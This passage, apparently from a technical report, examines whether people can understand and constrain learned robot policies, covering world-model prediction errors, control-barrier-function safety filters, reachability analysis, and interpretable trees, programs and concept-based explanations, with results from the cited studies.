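The design also made the images unusually informative. Singh and colleagues overfitted the agents by training them in kitchens that never changed, so that a small change would cause a failure. The generated images therefore probably looked much like the kitchen before the change, and participants could find the cause by spotting the difference. The study had no third group that saw ordinary pictures of the original kitchen, so it did not measure how much the reverse model added.

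Success at this task also doesn't establish that the images were faithful, because the reverse model learns which scenes tend to come before others and only indirectly what the policy prefers. The direct check is to build the generated scene in the simulator, run the policy and see whether it takes the action the user wanted.

Singh and colleagues hypothesise that users could then control an agent by changing its surroundings, but did not test this. They note that it would require a robust policy, which their agents lacked by design. A small grid world is also much simpler than a hospital. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

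### What a picture can leave out

DreamerV3's actor takes h and z as input, not the decoded image. The decoder is trained to reproduce the whole recorded image, so omitting a small detail adds little to its training loss, even if the policy's action depends on that detail. The decoded video of the corridor could omit the faint reflection that makes the robot swing left while showing the nurse's uniform, which doesn't affect the action, in full colour.

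Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct images, which suggests that much of what the decoder needs is also useful to the actor. But this is true on average, and it doesn't tell an engineer which part of the picture mattered this time. To find out whether the reflection mattered, she still has to edit it out and run the policy again. Some world models, such as *MuDreamer* (2024), a variant of DreamerV3, learn without reconstructing images and so offer no picture.

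In a WAM, the same network produces the predicted video and the proposed action, but the two can still differ. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) presents a check that works out the robot's motion from the video and compares it with the proposed action. If they match well, the video shows what the robot is about to attempt, though the real outcome may be different.

### How often the predictions are wrong

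Errors grow as a prediction reaches further ahead, because each predicted image becomes the basis for the next. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) identifies this drift as a main weakness of robot video models. If the corridor robot's model underestimates the nurse's walking speed by 10 centimetres per second, its prediction of her position will be off by 20 centimetres after two seconds and by half a metre after five. DreamZero limits this drift by replacing predicted images with real ones after each chunk of actions. This helps the robot, but an operator looking at a prediction for five seconds ahead sees it before real images can correct it.

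A generated video can also look convincing but be physically wrong. 1X reports that the robot sometimes succeeds in its generated videos when the real robot reaches too far or not far enough. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a world model trained specifically to follow actions accurately, and warns that even this model may generate plausible but incorrect contact when something blocks the camera's view.

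In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this optimism in 12 configurations of world models. They altered successful actions from tabletop tasks so that the actions should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and counted how often the generated video showed the failure. The table gives six of the results, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

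| World model | Task completed after a normal command | Failure shown after a failing command |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Happy Horse | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 58.0% | 87.2% |

The GR1 versions were trained further on mostly successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot. They became far better at predicting normal actions, but at predicting failures the smaller version got worse and the larger did not improve. Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to training data in which failures are rare, so the models learn that such scenes usually end well. Larger models did not reliably do better.

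Happy Horse and Wan 2.1 received the failing actions as written descriptions instead of motor commands, so their scores are not directly comparable with DreamDojo's. Wan 2.1's high score may also be misleading, because its videos often failed to show success even after a normal command. Automated judges produced all the scores and agreed with human experts in more than 85% of cases.

This error is a problem for operators because they would most want a warning when the robot's grip is too weak, and in those cases the larger DreamDojo models show a successful grasp about seven times in eight.

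Predictions about alternative actions may be even less reliable, because a robot's recordings contain few examples of actions it seldom takes. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) proposes a test that replays a wide range of commands in a simulator and compares the gripper's path there with its path in the generated video.

World models can be more dependable for judging a policy's average performance than for predicting a single attempt. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between results inside the company's world model and results on real robots. An engineer could use such a model to choose between two policies, but an operator can't infer from a high correlation whether the next grasp will hold.

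She can, however, compare each prediction with what happens next. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is the Future Compatible?* for two WAMs on simulated tasks and found that accurate predictions usually went with success. The AUC, which here is the chance that prediction and outcome match better in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, was 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. These figures cover only the tasks on which successful attempts had the better match on average, so they overstate how well the match would separate success from failure across all tasks.

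On other tasks, such as turning on a tap, the pattern reversed. The robot stalled, and the model correctly predicted an almost motionless scene. An alarm triggered only by prediction errors would not detect the stall.

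## Can people limit a learned policy without understanding it?

People can limit a learned policy without understanding it if they can state the limit precisely and the robot can detect when it is about to break that limit. For example, a hospital manager can keep the delivery robot at least half a metre away from people without knowing why its policy makes it swing left.

The usual tool is a safety filter, which sits between the policy and the motors and checks each action the policy outputs against a stated limit. An action that respects the limit passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter substitutes another action, commonly the nearest one that keeps the robot within the limit, which is the u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the limit. This resembles MPC with a constraint, but the filter minimises only the distance from the policy's action, so nobody has to write down what the robot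 should achieve.

### A speed rule for the corridor

Suppose the robot drives straight at a nurse standing still d metres away. Its margin is h = d − 0.5, and it stays within the limit as long as h is not negative. Approaching at speed v reduces the margin by v metres every second, so dh/dt = −v.

A filter that waited for the margin to reach zero would have to stop the robot dead. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

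dh/dt ≥ −αh

Engineers choose the rate α. With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −h, or v ≤ h. At d = 0.9 metres, the margin h is 0.4 metres, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.0 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.4. At 1.5 metres or more, the filter would not change that speed.

The allowed speed falls as the margin shrinks. Even if the policy keeps commanding 1.0 metres per second, the margin is still 0.15 metres after one second and 0.05 metres after two, and in theory it never reaches zero. Setting α to 2 would allow 0.8 metres per second at the same spot, so the robot would brake later and harder.

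If the distance sensor overstates the distance by 0.3 metres, it reads 1.2 metres when the nurse is 0.9 metres away, and the filter allows the robot to move at 0.7 metres per second. If the policy keeps moving the robot towards her as fast as the filter allows, the robot will be less than half a metre from her after about 0.85 seconds and will slowly approach 0.2 metres, but the log will show no violation of the limit.

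The guarantee also depends on the model of how people and objects move. If the nurse walks towards the robot at 1.0 metre per second, the condition becomes v ≤ h − 1.0, and when she is 0.9 metres away the robot has to reverse at 0.6 metres per second or faster. A filter that models her as stationary will let it move forward at up to 0.4 metres per second. If a wall behind the robot stops it from reversing, no action satisfies the condition.

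The filter needs no access to the policy's workings, so engineers can add it to a policy of any size. *VLSA* (2025) applies a barrier function to the movements that a vision-language-action model proposes, and represents the gripper and the obstacles as ellipsoids. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes similar filters for semantic limits, which depend on what objects are as well as where they are.

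Working software only approximates the mathematics. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm passing a tool through a shelf-like frame, along a path that deliberately clipped the edges. Their barrier filter averaged 16.8 collisions a run, against 19.3 for a controller that penalised closeness to obstacles and 44.1 for one that ignored them. With moving obstacles, the filter averaged slightly more collisions than the penalty-based controller, 2.05 against 1.55, but it spent less time violating the safety constraint in both scenes. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the controller's discrete steps and to a solver that only approximates the constraint at each step.

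### Finding the point of no return

The corridor rule assumed that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it is moving at 1.0 metre per second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. When it is 0.9 metres from the nurse, its margin is still 0.4 metres. But if it cannot steer around her, it will stop 0.4 metres from her, inside the limit, even if it immediately brakes as hard as it can.

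Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis finds these doomed states. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, give its central equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

g is the current margin and f predicts the next state. V is the smallest margin the robot would ever have if it took the best possible actions from now on. At 1.0 metre per second, V is −0.1, so the robot can no longer stop in time. At 0.4 metres per second, it needs 0.08 metres to stop, and V is 0.32.

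A last-resort filter does not change the policy's actions until V reaches zero, then switches to a fallback policy that only avoids failure. A smoother filter uses V as a barrier function and changes each action only as much as needed to preserve at least a set fraction of the current V.

Computing reachability exactly takes a lot of computation, and according to Oh and colleagues, even advanced methods typically handle no more than six state variables. For larger problems, engineers train a neural network to estimate V, so any guarantee depends on how accurate the network is. The learned V is also another network that people can't read, whereas they can quickly check a formula such as h = d − 0.5.

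### Limits that nobody can write as an equation

Nobody has a formula for how close a household robot is to spilling a bag of sweets, so in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used labelled images instead. They recorded 1,300 attempts by a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles, including 150 that ended in a spill, and marked the images that showed a failure. They trained a world model on the recordings and a classifier on the labels, then ran an approximate reachability analysis inside the world model.

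In a simulated version with blocks that must not topple, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The reachability estimate turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip.

On the real arm, a policy that had learned a bad grasp spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs without the filter and 26.4% of 15 runs with it. Three of the four spills with the filter lost a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. Nakamura and colleagues say the method has no formal assurance, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can all be wrong.

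This filter overrides the policy only as a last resort, and it can keep the sweets in the bag simply by never letting the robot lift the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, trained a smoother estimate that can nudge the policy towards a safe grasp. The share of attempts that finished the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

Filters of this kind inherit the faults of their world models. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations unlike its training data, so the filter may miss a failure. The optimism that Yang and colleagues measured in robot video models would be a serious fault here, because a filter whose model seldom predicts failure would seldom intervene.

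These filters can also block too many safe moves. A world model's short code for a scene may omit a detail that matters for safety, so a safe scene and a dangerous one can share a code, and the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this problem by grouping recorded moves with similar codes and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe moves that fall in a cell with a dangerous one. If 200 of 1,000 safe moves do, the overlap is 20%. The paper proves that a filter with one decision per cell must block at least that share of safe moves to block every recorded dangerous one.

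Engineers can calibrate such a filter so that it accepts a new dangerous move with a probability of at most, for example, 5%, provided that new dangers resemble those used for calibration. The bound holds even for a poor classifier, which typically meets it by refusing more safe moves, so a manager can't judge from the 5% figure alone whether the robot will complete its tasks. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a visual navigation task. The design with a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe moves and reached the most goals.

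*AnySafe* (2025) lets a person change the limit during use by supplying an image of what to avoid, which is much easier than writing an equation. However, the filter measures how similar a scene is to the image by comparing learned codes, so the person can't easily tell which scenes the new limit covers.

### Driving and flying with a filter

In experiments with people, a person usually drives in place of the policy, and the filter limits what that person can do. These studies measure how it feels to work under a filter, but they don't test whether a supervisor can choose good limits for a robot.

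Oh and colleagues put 83 people in a racing simulator, on a track with one opponent. Everyone drove for five minutes alone, ten minutes under their group's condition and five more alone. In the middle session, 29 people had a smooth filter, 29 had a last-resort filter and 25 had none. The researchers told all 83 that they might receive AI assistance.

Drivers with the smooth filter almost never left the track or hit the other car, and they had significantly fewer failures than drivers without a filter. The number of failures did not differ significantly between the two filters. The smooth filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the other filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the study's scale).

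Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter. The group without a filter felt most in control, but its lead over the smooth-filter group was not significant. A modest loss of felt control could still easily go undetected in groups of this size. People felt this much in control even while software was altering almost a third of their driving, which is a reason not to treat the feeling as a measure of actual control.

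Lap times did not differ significantly. Both filter groups got slower in the last session, when they drove without the filter again, while the group that never had a filter kept improving. Oh and colleagues see this as a possible sign of over-reliance, though this difference was not significant either. Drivers also rated the last-resort filter as unpredictable, but answers to the two statements behind that rating barely agreed, so the rating is weak evidence.

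Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) reports significantly higher success rates in a simulated race car and a balancing robot, and users generally felt that the assistance helped them carry out their intended commands. Guler and colleagues had ten people pick up cubes with a robot arm in virtual reality under six control modes. Some preferred no assistance, and others preferred assistance combined with the barrier filter. Ratings did not differ significantly between modes.

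### Does it help to explain an override?

People can end up working against a robot that overrides their commands without explanation. In *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024), people steered a robot through a brain-machine interface while software blended their commands with its own. When the robot didn't move as they had commanded, participants often thought the system had misread their input and steered the opposite way to correct it.

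The racing study can't show whether explanations prevent this, because both groups with a filter saw arrows showing the direction and size of each correction.

Zhang, Yang and Khurshid (2019), in *Haptic Teleoperation of UAVs through Control Barrier Functions*, turned the correction into a force on the joystick. The filter computed the nearest safe command and the joystick pushed the pilot's hand towards it, but the drone always followed the pilot's command. Twelve people each flew a simulated drone down a corridor eight times per condition. Of the 96 flights in each condition, 23 crashed without force feedback, 25 with an older method that pushes away from the most dangerous obstacle, and 3 with the barrier-based force. Pilots also found flying with the barrier-based force less mentally demanding than flying without feedback. The force both informs the pilot and moves her hand, and the study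 doesn't separate the two effects.

The closest test of explanation in words is *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), which played drivers in a simulator a message just before their car braked by itself. Messages that only described the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. They drove most safely when given both, but also had more negative feelings. The EU's Machinery Regulation calls for both, so manufacturers may find that operators prefer a less safe message.

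People seem to want some feedback. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people tried several interfaces for a robot that infers what its operator intends. On each of two tasks, only 12% preferred an interface without feedback, though this doesn't show that the feedback helped them.

### What a limit leaves open

If the hospital manager raises the minimum distance from 0.5 to 0.8 metres, a robot 0.9 metres from a stationary nurse may approach at only 0.1 metres per second. The manager can work this out without seeing the policy, and it will stay true after engineers retrain the policy if the sensors and brakes work. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used the same filter, designed to prevent spills, with a human operator, a bad policy and a good one. Such a limit does give people control, but over only one property of the robot's behaviour.

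Limiting a policy gives people very little insight into it. If the log records that the policy commanded 1.0 metre per second and was limited to 0.4, that fully explains why the robot slowed down, but not why the policy commanded such a high speed. At best, an engineer might notice that overrides cluster under the same lamp every morning and start investigating there.

A filter also lacks information about where the robot should go. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the nearest safe action may leave the robot stuck at the edge of an obstacle. In the corridor, it could stand half a metre from a parked bed indefinitely without breaking any limit. The paper proposes keeping the hard limit and adding a preference for actions that lead around the obstacle and back to the task, so the system also needs a route.

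These filters also can't detect that a robot is on the wrong errand. Suppose the policy misreads a label and takes a patient's medicine to the wrong ward. None of the filters would intervene as long as the robot kept its distance from people, stayed under the speed cap and spilled nothing. Labelled images would hardly help, because they work only for failures that someone can recognise in a picture, and a tray on the wrong bedside table looks much like a tray on the right one. Somebody has to know the policy's goal to catch this mistake in time.

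## Can a learned policy be built so that people can read it?

Engineers can make a learned policy readable by building it as a decision tree or a short program, or by making a network identify named concepts and base its decision on them. Someone who could read the delivery robot's policy might find the rule that makes it swing left, which no safety filter would reveal. Trees and programs are easiest to read when they work from a few meaningful numbers, such as distances and speeds. A robot that relies on cameras needs another network to supply those numbers, and people still can't read that network.

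### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests. The delivery robot's tree might first test whether a person is within two metres, then whether the gap on the left is wider than a metre. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which sets the action. A person can find out why the robot moved by following the path from the first test to the leaf.

Engineers can build a decision tree that imitates a trained network by recording what the network observes and does, then fitting the tree to the recordings. The tree can explain the network, as far as the two match, or replace it. If the tree replaces the network, it describes the robot's policy faithfully because it is the policy, but the robot may drive worse than it did with the network.

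Agreement, the share of steps on which the copy and the network choose the same action, can be a misleading way to judge a copy. If a tree agrees with its network on 98% of steps and a trip down the corridor takes 200 steps, the two will differ about four times per trip. If those differences occurred at random, fewer than one trip in fifty would have none.

The disagreements between the tree and the policy may not be random, and they may occur on the steps that matter. If the robot drives straight ahead for 196 steps and swings left for four, a tree with a single leaf, "straight ahead", also agrees with the policy 98% of the time, but it leaves out the left turn, the one movement people wanted explained.

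Small differences between the copy and the network can also grow when the copy drives. One wrong action may take the robot into a situation that the recordings of the network don't cover, and the copy's next action is then more likely to be wrong too. A training method called DAgger reduces this problem. Engineers let the copy drive, record what the network would have done in each situation the copy reaches, and add those actions to the training data.

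### Learning the tree directly

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained decision trees by reinforcement learning instead of copying a neural network. They call these trees Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs).

Yes-or-no tests are hard to train this way. Training improves a policy through many small adjustments, but a small change to a threshold usually has no effect on the action, and then suddenly a large one. Earlier methods therefore trained a soft tree, in which each test weighs all the inputs and gives a probability instead of an answer:

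p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of inputs, w their weights, b a threshold and α the steepness of the test. Engineers rounded the soft tree to an ordinary one after training, but this could make it perform much worse. On a lane-keeping task, one soft tree scored 464.7, while its rounded version scored −43,526.

ICCTs apply the rounding throughout training. Take a test with inputs 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 1:

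1. The method keeps only the input with the largest weight. The expression becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so p is about 0.95.
2. It turns the probability into an answer. Because 3 is positive, the answer is yes, and the decision follows one branch only.
3. At the leaf, a short formula computes the action from a few inputs.

The rounded tree chooses the actions during training, while the slope of the soft version guides the adjustments. People therefore read the same tree that was used in training.

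One ICCT lands a simulated spacecraft. One of its rules sets the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the sideways velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction. An engineer can check that rule or edit its thresholds. But trees with one input per leaf formula averaged 190.1 on this task, where a score above 200 counts as a successful landing. Allowing two inputs raised the average to 258.4 but made each leaf a little harder to read.

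The table compares average scores on four simulated tasks, with the number of leaves in brackets.

| Policy | Spacecraft landing | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring road | Figure-of-eight road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree copied from recordings | −285.5 (256) | −359.0 (256) | 503.2 (256) | 831.1 (256) |
| Tree copied with DAgger | 184.7 (32) | 395.2 (16) | 1,249.4 (31) | 1,113.8 (16) |
| ICCT, fixed action at each leaf | 192.4 (32) | 374.2 (16) | 1,271.7 (16) | 1,003.8 (16) |
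| ICCT, two inputs per leaf formula | 258.4 (8) | 458.5 (16) | 1,280.4 (16) | 1,088.6 (16) |
| Large neural network | 298.5 | 478.2 | 1,011.9 | 1,104.3 |

The trees copied from the network without DAgger did badly even with 256 leaves, which is a lot to read. DAgger made the copied trees better and smaller, and on the figure-of-eight road its tree scored slightly higher than the network it copied. ICCTs with a fixed action at each leaf, the fairest comparison with the copied trees, did not consistently beat the DAgger trees. Much of the ICCTs' advantage seems to come from the formulas at their leaves, which the copied trees lacked.

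Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs beat neural networks by 33% on the multi-lane road, but that figure compares them with the average of three networks of different sizes. The best of the three scored 1,239.5, about 3% below the best ICCT. Matching the networks is still a strong result, because the ICCTs had a few hundred parameters or fewer and the largest networks had more than 65,000.

The trees were also tested on a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. Over ten test drives, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. A network with 862 parameters also had none, while one with 71,426 parameters had one collision, two cases of hard braking and three unsafe lane changes. Another four-leaf tree, with one input per leaf formula, made 30 unsafe lane changes. A readable tree is therefore not necessarily safe, though its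 readability would make the fault easier to look for.

Small trees are also quicker to check exhaustively. An engineer might want to know whether the car can ever accelerate hard when a person is within five metres. Each leaf covers a definite range of inputs, so software can go through the leaves and compute the largest acceleration each one allows. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The equivalent problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

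To test readability, Paleja and colleagues gave 34 people the inputs to a policy and asked them to work out its output. People were more accurate and significantly faster with a tree than with a neural network. A written list of the tree's rules worked as well as a diagram. This shows that people can follow the calculation when they have the inputs, but the nurse in the corridor would have to judge the distances herself while the robot was moving.

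### Working beside a robot with a readable tree

An earlier study led by Paleja was a harder test of readable trees, because people had to work with a robot as well as read its policy. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), a person and a simulated robot built a house together in the game Minecraft. The robot used one tree to infer what the person was doing and another to choose its own action. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, with only four leaves each.

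In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short status line giving the tree's current output, and the full tree with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted the game to ask questions. Explanations made no significant difference to people's perception of what was happening in the game. Both kinds improved comprehension of how the robot made its decisions. Only the full tree significantly improved projection, the ability to predict what the robot would do next or what it would do if its inputs changed.

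These are real gains in insight, but the participants only had to watch. In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house with the robot as fast as they could. The researchers classed 17 of them as experts and 13 as novices, based on how quickly they had built it alone.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with no explanation. The full tree gave them no such benefit, and they were significantly slower with it than with the status line. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display covered both of the robot's trees instead of one. Yet participants rated the robot with the full tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without an explanation.

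Paleja and colleagues suggest that reading the display took more of the experts' attention than the information justified. The experts may also have had little to learn about the robot, because the researchers had used a pilot study with 30 people to make it highly cooperative. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after seeing two clusters in the build times, so the exact split between experts and novices needs to be replicated. Even so, the display that best helped spectators predict the robot had only a handful of rules, and it did not help either group build faster.

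### Policies written as programs

A program can express things that are awkward in a tree, such as calculations that combine several inputs. But good programs are hard to find, because there are infinitely many possible programs and most random strings of code do not run.

Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, used a language model to narrow the search. Engineers provide a task description, a simple starting program and a function that scores performance. The language model receives two of the best programs so far and writes an improved version in Python. A simulator runs the new program, the software stores it if it scores well, and the cycle repeats. Ten populations of programs develop separately, and the least promising populations restart with good programs from the others. After the search, only the chosen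 program controls the robot.

One search produced a controller for a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. The program has two rules:

- If the pendulum is within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of upright, push against its lean and its speed, in proportion to both.
- Otherwise, push as hard as possible in the direction it is already swinging.

The second rule builds up the swing and the first balances the pendulum at the top, so an engineer can see at once why this should work.

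The program for a harder task, catching a ball on a string in a cup, was less clear. It contained ten conditions, including some that could never apply because they referred to positions outside the cup's range. Bosio and Mueller had to remove these and regroup the rest to reveal the strategy, which was mostly to swing the ball with a vertical stroke.

They then improved the program by hand. They noticed in simulation that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. They ran the old and new programs 10,000 times each, and significantly fewer attempts with the new program ended without a catch after 15 seconds. This is a clear case of human control, and the code made the repair easy, but they found the fault by watching the robot rather than reading the code.

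They were also experts working on their own system with no time pressure. They suggest user studies as a next step. For tasks with three and eight inputs, each search tried roughly 10,000 programs and took about ten hours on one graphics card. A policy that folds laundry from camera images would be far harder to write as a page of conditions.

### Passing a decision through named concepts

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) makes a smaller change to a learned policy, keeping most of the original network and making only the last stage of the decision readable. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, applied it to a planner from the self-driving company Motional. The planner had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving to score possible paths by how closely they resemble what a person would do.

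With CW-Net added, the car chooses a path as follows:

1. Perception software turns the sensor data into a description of the objects around the car.
2. The planner generates 146 candidate paths.
3. A network combines the scene with each path i to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ, that nobody can read.
4. A classifier C turns those numbers into concept values, cᵢ = C(zᵢ). The concepts include "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
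5. A new final layer R′ gives the path a score, R′(cᵢ), and the car follows the path with the highest score.

In the original planner, the final layer scored zᵢ directly. To build CW-Net, the researchers trained only the classifier and the new final layer, and left everything before them unchanged. Training gave equal weight to matching human-readable labels for each scene and to choosing the same path as the original planner. One version learned eight concepts from 500,000 labelled scenes, and another learned ten from three million.

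Kenny and colleagues call these explanations causally faithful because the concept values are the only information the final layer receives. Suppose the delivery robot worked this way with two concepts, "close to person" and "obstacle ahead", and scored each path as 1 minus the sum of their values. The left-hand path has values of 0.2 and 0.1, so it scores 0.7. The right-hand path has values of 0.1 and 0.8, so it scores 0.1. The robot goes left because "obstacle ahead" is much higher for the right-hand path. If a reflection produced the 0.8, the explanation would still be faithful to the decision, even though there was no obstacle in the corridor.

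This is a stronger basis for an explanation than a tree that imitates the network from outside, but the guarantee covers only the final stage. The dashboard can show that the planner registered a stopped vehicle, but not what in the scene caused it to do so. The final layer is a small neural network that combines all the concepts, so a high value for one concept just before the car brakes does not prove that the concept caused the braking. An engineer could test this by lowering the value and recalculating the scores. The dashboard also shows concept values only for the path the car chose, although the choice depends on how those values compare across all 146 paths.

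The concept names may also describe the values incompletely. In simulation, CW-Net's driving performance differed from the original planner's by less than 1%, even though its classifier often labelled scenes wrongly. The values therefore probably contain information about good driving that their names do not describe. If so, a driver who reads "close to another vehicle: 90%" does not see all the information that the final layer takes from that number.

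### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a researcher and a support engineer on board. They waited for the car to do something odd, rather than staging surprises, and recorded what the driver thought before and after considering the display. They do not report how many safety drivers took part or how many years of experience they had.

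The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car drove on.

At another spot, the car stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked just before the stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

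The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Over time the driver noticed this and became more cautious, switching on self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception software had detected the cyclist but the engineers had not set up the planner to use that information. From outside, the car seemed to handle cyclists well because a separate emergency system braked when the planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist.

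The cyclist test is the most persuasive of the three, because the display led a driver to distrust good behaviour that was hiding a fault. The parked-vehicle case is weaker evidence for causal faithfulness because it used an alternative design. In that design, the classifier runs alongside the original final layer and does not influence the car, so its concepts only interpret the decision. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that this design may be less faithful, but find it simpler and still useful.

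The version used for the zone and the cone also had no concept for either of them, so the display could not have confirmed the driver's first guess in either case, even if the guess had been right. Those guesses were ruled out largely by moving the car and removing the cone, and the display helped by giving ideas for what else to test.

### Do the concepts help other people?

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the drivers' experience was typical by showing recordings of the three events to nine Motional drivers, engineers and test specialists and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if the situation changed and rated their confidence. They then watched the same video with the concept display and answered again.

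Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their understanding of the reason. Improvement included switching to the right answer, becoming more confident in a right answer, or becoming less confident in a wrong one. People whose understanding improved also tended to make better predictions. No comparison group watched the video twice without the display. The display also named the concept behind the correct answer, so some participants may have read the answer off it.

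A larger study had a comparison group. The researchers drove in Las Vegas for several hours with CW-Net running in the background, then selected six surprising moments and six ordinary ones. After excluding one person, they had 51 people who saw videos of these moments with concepts and 48 who saw them with the car's speed and steering. After each video, the screen went blank and participants answered six two-choice questions.

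The table gives the effect of the concepts as Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people who saw the concepts did better.

| Ability tested | Surprising moments | Ordinary moments |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what the planner is taking into account | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension: why the car is acting this way | 1.00 | −0.51 |
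| Projection: what it would do in a changed situation | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three gains for surprising moments were statistically significant. They were largest for what the display showed directly and smallest for prediction, the ability a driver needs most. The gain of 0.61 in prediction is still substantial, and the comparison group shows that it did not come just from having numbers on the screen.

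None of the differences for ordinary moments was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and they conclude that the concepts do no significant harm in routine driving. But without the correction, the drop of 0.51 in comprehension would have been significant (p ≈ 0.01 for groups of this size). Most driving is routine, so a larger study should check whether the concepts lead people to see problems where there are none.

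A human was driving in every Las Vegas video, because the researchers considered the experimental planner unsafe for public roads. They chose moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track, such as stopping without an obvious need. The concept values came from real traffic, but they did not cause the car's movements. The study shows that people can use concepts to reason about a car, but the answers it counted as correct depend on the assumption that the planner would have behaved the same way for the reasons displayed.

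### When the concepts are wrong

Averaged across the concepts, CW-Net's classifier detected 77% of the held-out scenes where a concept applied (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). Performance varied widely by concept, with scores of 0.82 for driving slowly and close to zero for cyclists on a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. These results are much weaker than the description in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which credits the large training set with enabling CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in many settings.

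Kenny and colleagues answer that a badly recognised concept can be especially informative. If the network cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, the low accuracy may reveal why the car fails at lights. They also expect better-trained planners to distinguish more concepts by themselves. The answer is convincing for engineers, who can investigate a suspicious value afterwards, as they did with the cyclist, but it helps a driver less. A low value for "close to cyclist" might mean that the car is about to hit someone, or that the planner is slowing it down properly because of another concept, and the driver has to act before anyone can find out which.

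The choice of planner also affects how far the results extend. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) explains that the team used an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which CW-Net could help explain. In simulations that began from a standstill, that planner avoided collisions in only 81% of cases. A poor planner produces plenty of unexpected behavior to study, but with a better one, drivers would see fewer errors and might lose the habit of checking the display.

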